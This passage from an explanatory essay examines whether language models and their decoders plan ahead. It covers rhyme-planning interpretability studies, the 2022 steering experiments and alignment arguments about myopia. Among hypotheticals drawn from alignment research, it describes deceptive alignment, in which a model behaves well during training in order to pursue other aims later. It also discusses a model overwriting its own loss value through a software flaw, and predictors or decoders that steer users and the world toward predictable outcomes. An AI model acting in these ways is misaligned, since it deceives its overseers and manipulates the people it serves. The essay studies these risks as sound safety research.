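- When the experimenters froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through intermediate features that promote a particular article.

This is good causal evidence that the network computes a later word and uses it to choose an earlier one. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models, which had no instruction training, were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned versions, so pre-training is enough to produce the ability. The incentive argument predicts this, because the network looks ahead to get the current token right.

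### Rhymes chosen in advance

An article such as "an" comes one word before the noun. Rhyming verse can test whether a model looks further ahead, because the last word of a line can affect all the words before it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

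According to Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), *What's the plan?*, the tracing found features for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the last word. When they added features for "green", the line ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme with the first line. Maar and colleagues note that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check.

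Later studies of open models reached different conclusions about how common looking ahead is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This produced the intended rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it, and the middle of the second line often changed too. Google's Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with a line ending in "sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

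Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line prepares for its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. In all the models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, and they conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. The result has other possible explanations. For example, a first line about night tends to produce a second line about night, which leads to "light" or "bright" even if the network never chose a rhyme in advance.

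Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. For 985 first lines, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. The networks seemed to start the second line with little preparation and to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second. A few features did prepare short phrases such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like these in plain stories, at most 10% of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the earlier words to fit it.

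The findings may conflict partly because the studies intervened at different positions. At the last word of the first line, a hidden state has to represent the sound of that word, so changing it changes the rhyme even if the network has planned nothing. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes could decode information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and this signal was stronger in larger models.

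Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, a figure based on five pairs of prompts with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads that copy rhyme information to the line break. In every other model, including Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even where the probes found a strong signal. Those models kept reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest model tested lacked the effect.

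Even the clearest case, the rabbit couplet, is consistent with myopic action. Human poets choose their rhymes in advance and write lines that lead up to them, so the training text has this structure. A model that accurately predicts each word of such a line must give more probability to "like a starving" when "rabbit" is a likely ending. By the chain rule, sampling from accurate next-token probabilities reproduces lines that build towards their rhymes, without sacrificing accuracy on any token for the sake of a later one. Interventions on rhyme features can show that the network represents a later word and uses it, but not that the network gives the earlier words more probability than they have in real verse.

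### The 2022 steering experiments

In 2022, alignment researchers Murphy and Megan tried to test directly whether models act myopically. They defined a non-myopic model as one that accepts a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over several tokens. Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. One was a friendly offer of help, and the other combined an insult with false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake.

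The experiment measured the probabilities of only the two labels. A label is harmless in itself, so the idea was that a model would avoid the label of the insulting answer only if it took into account the text that would follow. The experiment used 1,088 prompts where only one answer was insulting, and 1,122 control prompts where both answers were friendly or both were offensive.

Murphy and Megan tested four sizes of GPT-3 and the corresponding InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The base models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly preferred the friendly answer's label, and the fourth, Curie, did not differ clearly from its base model. On the control prompts, all the InstructGPT models were close to indifferent. The prompts combined about 32 sets of answers with about 25 templates, so they advise treating the error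 bars as somewhat wider than shown.

They first expected this behaviour to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of complete answers. They later noted that OpenAI had instead trained most of these models to imitate human-written answers and the model outputs that people rated highest. That is ordinary next-token training on selected text, so the incentive to sacrifice accuracy now for a later gain is weaker than they had supposed.

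Murphy and Megan also recognized that their test can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A model that considers only the next token could avoid "A" because the letter appears next to an insult in the prompt. They announced a follow-up with two kinds of prompt. In one, the label alone would be a complete answer. In the other, such as a coin flip that decides which sentence to say, the model would be expected to repeat the whole sentence. They would count it as evidence against myopia if a model avoided the insulting option more strongly with the second kind of prompt.

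Another researcher objected that an accurate next-token predictor would behave the same way. Suppose the prompt describes a conversation in which the assistant never says anything offensive. A good predictor gives "A" a low probability, because a conversation that continued with "A" would be less likely to fit that description. Training on polite answers gives a model the same expectation without the prompt. The objection also applies to the follow-up, since polite speakers have more reason to avoid an option they would have to say aloud. Murphy and Megan replied that the behaviour would still suggest non-myopia in a model trained on whole completions and given no such prompt. That inference depends on how developers trained the model, so the test alone can't establish non-myopia.

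### What a direct test would compare

Testing myopic action requires comparing a model's probabilities with the true frequencies of the next token. Murphy and Megan sketch such a test for base models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text. In 9,999 cases, ordinary, varied English comes next. In the other case, a strange string of symbols comes next, followed by a long run of the letter "a". A model with myopic action gives the strange string a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A model that gave up accuracy on the next token to make later tokens easier to predict would give the string a higher probability, because the run of "a"s is almost perfectly predictable.

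Real networks estimate such rare events badly, so one example would prove little. A convincing test would use many pairs of tokens whose frequencies are known and whose continuations differ in predictability, and check whether the model's errors favour the token with the more predictable continuation. Average loss is too coarse to detect this bias, because the shift from 0.60 to 0.59 in the running example changes the loss by 0.0002, far below the differences that Wu and colleagues measured. Murphy and Megan would be surprised to find such a bias in GPT-3. None of the experiments above made this comparison, so the case for myopic action in base models rests mainly on the incentive argument.

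The comparison doesn't work for models trained by reinforcement learning on complete responses, because no fixed text supplies the correct frequencies. Their next-token probabilities should differ from the base model's, since the training favors tokens that lead to higher expected reward. An experimenter could still compare the model before and after training to check whether tokens usually followed by higher-reward text became more likely and others less likely.

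## Arguments over whether predictors are myopic once a decoder is attached

A decoder can give a system a planning horizon that its network lacks. Alignment researchers mostly leave the decoder out when they argue about whether predictors are myopic, so readers can easily mistake a claim about the network for a claim about the whole system.

### What researchers mean by a myopic predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could safely use a very capable predictor. They call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction possible and does not "choose early outputs to make future predictions easier". Much of their plan assumes that the predictor is myopic. They expect that a purely predictive model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it were predicting an agent that would.

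Hubinger and colleagues care about myopia mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Such a model has to value something in the future enough to act against its aims during training, and a fully myopic model values nothing in the future. They describe pre-training as a highly myopic objective "on its face", but they don't treat it as settled that the resulting model is myopic.

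A pseudonymous writer on an alignment forum defends a related property, goal agnosticism. A system is goal agnostic if nobody can accurately describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if dangerous behaviour has a negligible probability by default. The writer argues from the variety of the training text. A model might learn to predict both chess players, who try to win, and antichess players, who try to lose their pieces. If it carried a preference from one game into the other, its predictions would get worse and training would correct the error. Because the text comes from millions of different writers, programs and records, hardly any preference could apply to all of it.

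On this view, a base model's objective is broad because it covers many contexts, and dense because every token gets its own immediate score. It is also shallow, because the model's task is complete once it outputs its probabilities, and no further action in the world could improve the result.

janus separates the predictor from the characters it simulates. According to the "prediction orthogonality thesis" in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider this basically right.

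Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, which he presents as very rough intuitions, argues that training tends to remove any part of a network that answers one training question slightly worse in a way that makes the next one much easier. That part alone is penalized for the worse answer, but the easier question rewards every part that answers it well, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. Demski compares these other parts to parasites. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward the worse first answer because it tracks how much a strategy helps over time.

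These writers describe different things. Hubinger and colleagues define myopia by how a predictor chooses its outputs. Goal agnosticism is about preferences about the world, and Demski's argument is about what training reinforces.

### Three claims that share a name

The statement "predictors are myopic" can mean any of these:

- The training loss is myopic. It scores each next-token prediction on its own, and no prediction changes the text that the model has to predict later.
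- The output distribution is myopic. The network's next-token probabilities are its best estimates, with no shift towards tokens that are easy to continue.
- The deployed system is myopic. The text that users receive contains no token chosen for its effect on later ones.

The claim about the loss is true by construction for pre-training, but false for reinforcement learning on complete responses, where an early token affects a later reward.

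The claim about the distribution doesn't follow strictly from the claim about the loss, and it rests on the incentive argument because nobody has yet run the direct test. Demski warns that training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that searches for outputs serving some objective. As one coherent structure, it could collect all the credit for a sacrifice, so the argument about parasites would no longer apply. It could also give myopic answers throughout training while having longer-term aims. Hubinger and colleagues add that a good predictor of human text has to predict people, who plan ahead. They therefore expect trained models to contain machinery for long-term planning, even if the models use it only to predict.

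One commenter on the 2022 steering experiments doubted that the distinction between myopic and non-myopic prediction is useful. The best prediction of the next token and the best prediction of the next twenty come from the same probability distribution, so a perfect predictor gains nothing by trading one off against the other. That is correct for prediction, but a decoder also has to choose which tokens to output, and the most probable text may not begin with the most probable token.

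### Beam search makes the system non-myopic

In the running example, beam search returns "Thanks" because the more likely opening, "The", splits its probability among three animals. If the model instead gave "cat" a probability of 0.90 after "The", "The cat" would have a probability of 0.54, and beam search would open with "The".

The first-step probabilities are identical in the two cases, so greedy decoding opens with "The" both times. Beam search changes its first token, even though only the predictability of the later text differs. It therefore chooses an early output because the rest will be easier to predict, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition rules out. Developers use beam search partly for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes greedy decoding for missing good texts in which an improbable early token leads to a better whole.

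Attaching beam search does not change the network's weights, its training loss, or the probabilities it computes for any prefix. The claims that the loss and the distribution are myopic are therefore as well supported as before, but the claim that the deployed system is myopic is false. The same holds for power sampling, which gives a graded preference to tokens with predictable continuations.

Hubinger and colleagues could answer that their definition describes a model, not a model with a decoder. That is a fair reading, and beam search doesn't refute what they say about models. But on that reading, a guarantee about the model doesn't extend to the model and decoder together. Someone might also object that beam search never looks ahead and only keeps several candidates until it can compare them. But the definition doesn't depend on how the system chooses its output. The final comparison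 uses whole-text scores, so later tokens determine which earlier ones the user sees.

Developers can also give a network a decoder's preference for predictable continuations by training it on the decoder's outputs. Tomihari and Sato did this with approximate samples from the power distribution.

### The objection that beam search hardly matters

Another commenter on the steering experiments used beam search to object to the whole approach. The commenter argued that beam search would trivially remove almost all myopia within a sentence, but found it hard to believe that this would meaningfully change alignment outcomes. In the commenter's view, myopia about the next word is a compelling metaphor, but it isn't clear that it corresponds to myopia on the timescales over which actions matter.

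The record of beam search supports this. Translation systems have used it for years, and the known results of searching harder are failures of quality: blank translations, copied inputs and repeated phrases. None of them looks like an attempt to gain influence, because the score consists entirely of the model's own probabilities for a piece of text. The score doesn't change if nobody reads the text, and it stops at the end marker. Beam search also adds no new computation to the network. Another commenter thought myopia was relevant only to the extent that it resembles the reasoning that could lead to deceptive alignment, and would not have put this kind among the five most important risk factors.

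The objection succeeds against anyone who judges a system's safety by whether its decoder looks ahead. It is weaker against the people who ran the steering experiments, because they were interested in the network. They reasoned that a model that infers later words only to predict the next one is plausibly free of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. A network that gave up accuracy now for a later gain would be worrying because it had learned to pursue something over time.

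Beam search can give up probability on the next token to get a more probable sequence, and it does this with a short program whose objective anyone can read. If the network made this trade itself, the objective would be hidden in its weights, and nobody would know what it was or how far ahead it extended. Two systems could therefore look equally far ahead and write the same sentence, yet deserve different levels of concern.

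### What would make a longer horizon matter

If ordinary beam search is harmless, its horizon could still become important in combination with something else. There are three plausible additions.

A decoder could score states of the world instead of the probability of text. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which a predictor forecasts what cameras will show, and a planner always picks the action after which they are predicted to show the most happy people. The planner may pick an action that only makes people look happy. This can happen even if the predictor is perfectly myopic and accurate, because the planner supplies the goal. A longer horizon gives the planner more steps in which to find such an action. The tree searches that score web pages are early, limited systems of this type.

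The defender of goal agnosticism made a similar concession when a reader proposed a tree search with an evaluation function that the user fills in. The defender answered that such a system might qualify as goal agnostic, but that a bad evaluation function could lead to bad results and that a search over world states has a different default from a language model alone. A system built from goal-agnostic parts isn't guaranteed to be goal agnostic itself.

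The effects of a longer search depend on the score it maximizes. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports experiments with a reward for each token that is meant to track human preferences rather than measure likelihood. Beam search on this reward tended to collapse, and adding beams did not always improve the output, which the paper compares to over-optimization of an imperfect reward. Giving the reward more weight and applying an entropy threshold made wider beams helpful in some cases. The search still covers only a single text, so these results aren't evidence of planning in the world.

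A decoder could also account for effects that last beyond one output. Suppose a chat system can end a reply with "What would you like to know?", at a probability of 0.20, or "Shall I continue?", at 0.05. Answers to the first question vary, so the model assigns the most likely one a probability of only 0.05, but it assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.80 after the second. A decoder that scores only its own reply chooses the first question. A decoder that also scores the user's predicted answer chooses the second, because 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 is greater than 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01.

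A decoder that scored a whole simulated conversation, including the user's replies, would steer people towards predictable answers, even though its score is only text probability. Ordinary decoders avoid this problem because they stop at the end of the system's turn. A developer who extended the score past that point would remove the protection, perhaps without noticing.

The third addition is a network whose probabilities take the search into account. An exact search can turn a tiny change in one probability into a completely different output. If the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.66 after "The", the sequence "The fox" has a probability of 0.396, and the search returns "Thanks". At 0.67, the sequence probability is 0.402, and the search always returns "The fox". With plain sampling, the same change would raise the share of "The fox" replies by only 0.6 percentage points.

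A network that modeled its decoder and had its own preferences about the output could therefore steer that output with distortions too small to show up in its average loss. This would require situational awareness, here meaning knowledge of how people use the network. Hubinger and colleagues think this awareness is only minimally useful for pre-training, so it might develop late, though they expect it eventually to improve predictions. No experiment in the earlier sections found a network exploiting its decoder in this way.

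### Myopia per token and per episode

Alignment researchers also distinguish myopia by the unit over which a system optimizes. A system with per-token myopia gives no weight to anything after the current token. One with per-episode myopia may plan within an episode, such as a reply or a task, but gives no weight to later episodes.

A later essay in Demski's 2019 sequence offers a way to write this down. Each decision n gets a weight w(n, i), which is how much it counts the reward at step i. With the log-probability of each token as the reward, the decoders differ as follows:

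| Decoder | Tokens that a decision counts |
|---|---|
| Greedy | only the current token |
| K-step lookahead | the current token and the next K − 1 |
| Whole-text search | every remaining token of the same text |
| Search over a whole conversation | every remaining token, including later replies |

In this scheme, an objective is myopic if different decisions put different weights on the same reward. A two-step lookahead is myopic, which explains its failure in the example from Trauger and Tewari, where its first decision gave no weight to the third token but its next decision did. An exact search over one text avoids this conflict because every decision counts all the tokens it can still affect. It is myopic only at the boundary between one text and the next.

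Several people in the discussion of the steering experiments wanted to use "myopic" only to describe whether a system looks beyond the current episode. One called a system non-myopic only if it gives something up to gain in a later episode. Another pointed out that a model whose completions depend on each other in this way breaks a basic design assumption, that completions are independent given the training data and the prompt. An example would be a model that writes one answer to influence how a reviewer rates a different answer.

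How far ahead a model's goals extend matters in training by debate, where two models argue and a judge rewards the winner. If a debater cares only about the current debate, developers want it to plan several arguments ahead. But if it cares about all its debates, it might argue honestly throughout training so that it can behave differently afterwards.

Per-token myopia should be easier to verify than per-episode myopia, even though it is the stricter condition. Verifying it only requires checking whether there is any optimization over several steps. If a network does plan, verifying per-episode myopia also requires finding out how far the optimization extends, which is harder. This difficulty disappears when beam search does the optimizing, because the code specifies where the score ends. The difficulty remains for networks trained on complete responses, because the developers know how far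 the reward extended but not what the network learned to optimize for.

### Sampling from a far-sighted character

A system can also write far-sighted text without maximizing anything. Suppose a base model continues a collection of letters by a con artist. The first letter asks for nothing and builds trust, and the fifth asks for money. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the decoder simply samples from them, the model writes such letters as often as con artists do. The character in the text plans over months, even though the loss, the distribution and the system are all myopic.

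A search for probable text can choose differently from the agent being predicted. A strong chess player may give up a queen to reach a position that is hard for anyone else to predict. An accurate predictor gives the sacrifice the probability that the player would make it. A decoder that searches for the most probable game record may avoid the sacrifice, because the uncertain moves after it lower the probability of the whole record. Experimenters could test for this difference by changing how predictable the continuation is while keeping its value to the player the same. The sampled player's choice should stay the same, but the choice of the decoder that maximizes probability may change.

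A myopic predictor can still be dangerous if people connect it to tools. One forum participant imagined a model that imitates a conversation among ten smart people at a thousand times human speed and can send network packets and read the responses. The participant argued that this system would come close to optimizing the world, even though it would only sample the next token. The defender of goal agnosticism agreed that even an ideal predictor could lead to disaster in relatively few steps, but still saw goal agnosticism as a foundation to build on, because a goal-agnostic model has no motive to hide how it works from people inspecting it.

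The distinction between sampling and maximizing is not always sharp either. Hubinger and colleagues want to steer predictors by conditioning, which means asking what the model would predict given some observation. Sampling from the power distribution at α = 2 is also a form of conditioning, because it is equivalent to drawing two independent replies and conditioning on them matching. The result is an accurate conditional prediction, but it still favours openings with predictable continuations. A system that only conditions a predictor can therefore still favour a less probable next token because its continuations are more predictable.

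### Predictions that bring themselves about

A predictor can influence the world even if it doesn't optimize for later predictions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that forecasts a stock's price and whose owners trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, people sell and the price falls.

Suppose the chance that a price falls is 40% when the forecast is below 70%, and 95% when the forecast is 70% or more, because then people sell. Forecasts of 40% and 95% are both accurate once people have reacted to them, with average losses of 0.673 and 0.199 respectively (in natural logarithms). A system that chose its forecast to minimize its own loss would announce 95% and cause the sell-off. Doing so would not lower its loss on later questions, so the system would satisfy the definition of a myopic predictor.

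Hubinger and colleagues conclude from such cases that even a model that maximizes the accuracy of one prediction at a time has an incentive to push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. They note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. A non-myopic model would have further incentives, such as to arrange to receive easier questions.

The forecast can also settle on such a point without anyone optimizing for it. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, another part of Demski's sequence, is a story about a machine that answers questions about the future. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking the machine the same question. Each answer becomes one of the facts the machine uses for the next, until the answer stops changing. In the stock example, a first forecast of 20% would lead to 40%, which then repeats, while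 a mistaken first forecast of 75% would lead to 95% and stay there. The process needs no self-awareness and no preference between the two results, so the first forecast determines which one it reaches.

Pre-training doesn't reward a network for choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, because the text it predicts already exists. The concern is that people will later consult the model about a future its answers can change, and especially that the model will be trained on the outcomes of those forecasts. The decoder might make this worse when the forecast is a long story about coming events, because a search for the most probable story will favour futures in which each event is predictable from the last. This follows from how whole-sequence search works, but nobody has tested it on forecasts that people act on.

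Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Supervised learning may stop a model from manipulating later questions, but a sufficiently capable model could still manipulate the current one. For example, it might have learned to care about the number in memory that records its loss, and output a string that exploits a software flaw to overwrite that number. One reply was that training should favour simpler aims, because caring about a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that simpler aims would do less well if training continued for long enough. Demski accepted that his notions were not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker one. Myopia limits how far ahead a system optimizes, but not the means it uses.

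Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. One is to ask for predictions about a world in which nobody sees the predictor's answer. People could commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask what happens in that case. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this, because other AI systems might still predict the predictor and react to the answer it would have given. They see somewhat more hope in asking about worlds without powerful AI systems.

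### How deployed systems choose their tokens

Aboulalaâ reports that chat systems in 2026 mostly use sampling, so the argument about beam search applies directly to few of them. The table shows how the three claims apply to the main combinations.

| System | Is the training loss myopic? | Are the probabilities myopic? | Is the whole system myopic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain sampling or greedy decoding | Yes | Probably | Probably |
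| Base model, beam search or power sampling | Yes | Probably | No |
| Chat model trained on ratings of whole replies, sampling | No | No | No, within a reply |
| Agent trained on the results of whole tasks, sampling | No | No | No, within a task |

The last two rows describe the products most people use. Their horizon comes from training, not from the decoder. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding would not make them myopic, because their next-token probabilities already account for later reward.

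Researchers also disagree about what kind of system this training produces. Under what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, the trained model is still a predictor, and the reward has only selected which kind of text it predicts, such as the replies of a very helpful assistant. In support, they cite a result by Korbak and colleagues that training with a penalty for diverging from the base model approaches a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

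They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, because the result describes the ideal distribution over texts but not how a network produces it. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent and then discard everything except that agent's planning, since the model no longer has to predict anyone else. A complicated condition might also be harder for a network to represent than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Mixing ordinary pre-training into the later training could help, because it forces the model to remain a general predictor. If the hypothesis is false, a product that samples one token at a time could contain a long-horizon optimizer, which beam search only superficially resembles.

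General accounts of practice also leave out what a particular company runs behind its interface. A service could generate ten complete replies by ordinary sampling and return the one that a separate model scores highest. The service would then be selecting whole texts by a learned score, and a user who saw only the returned reply could not tell.
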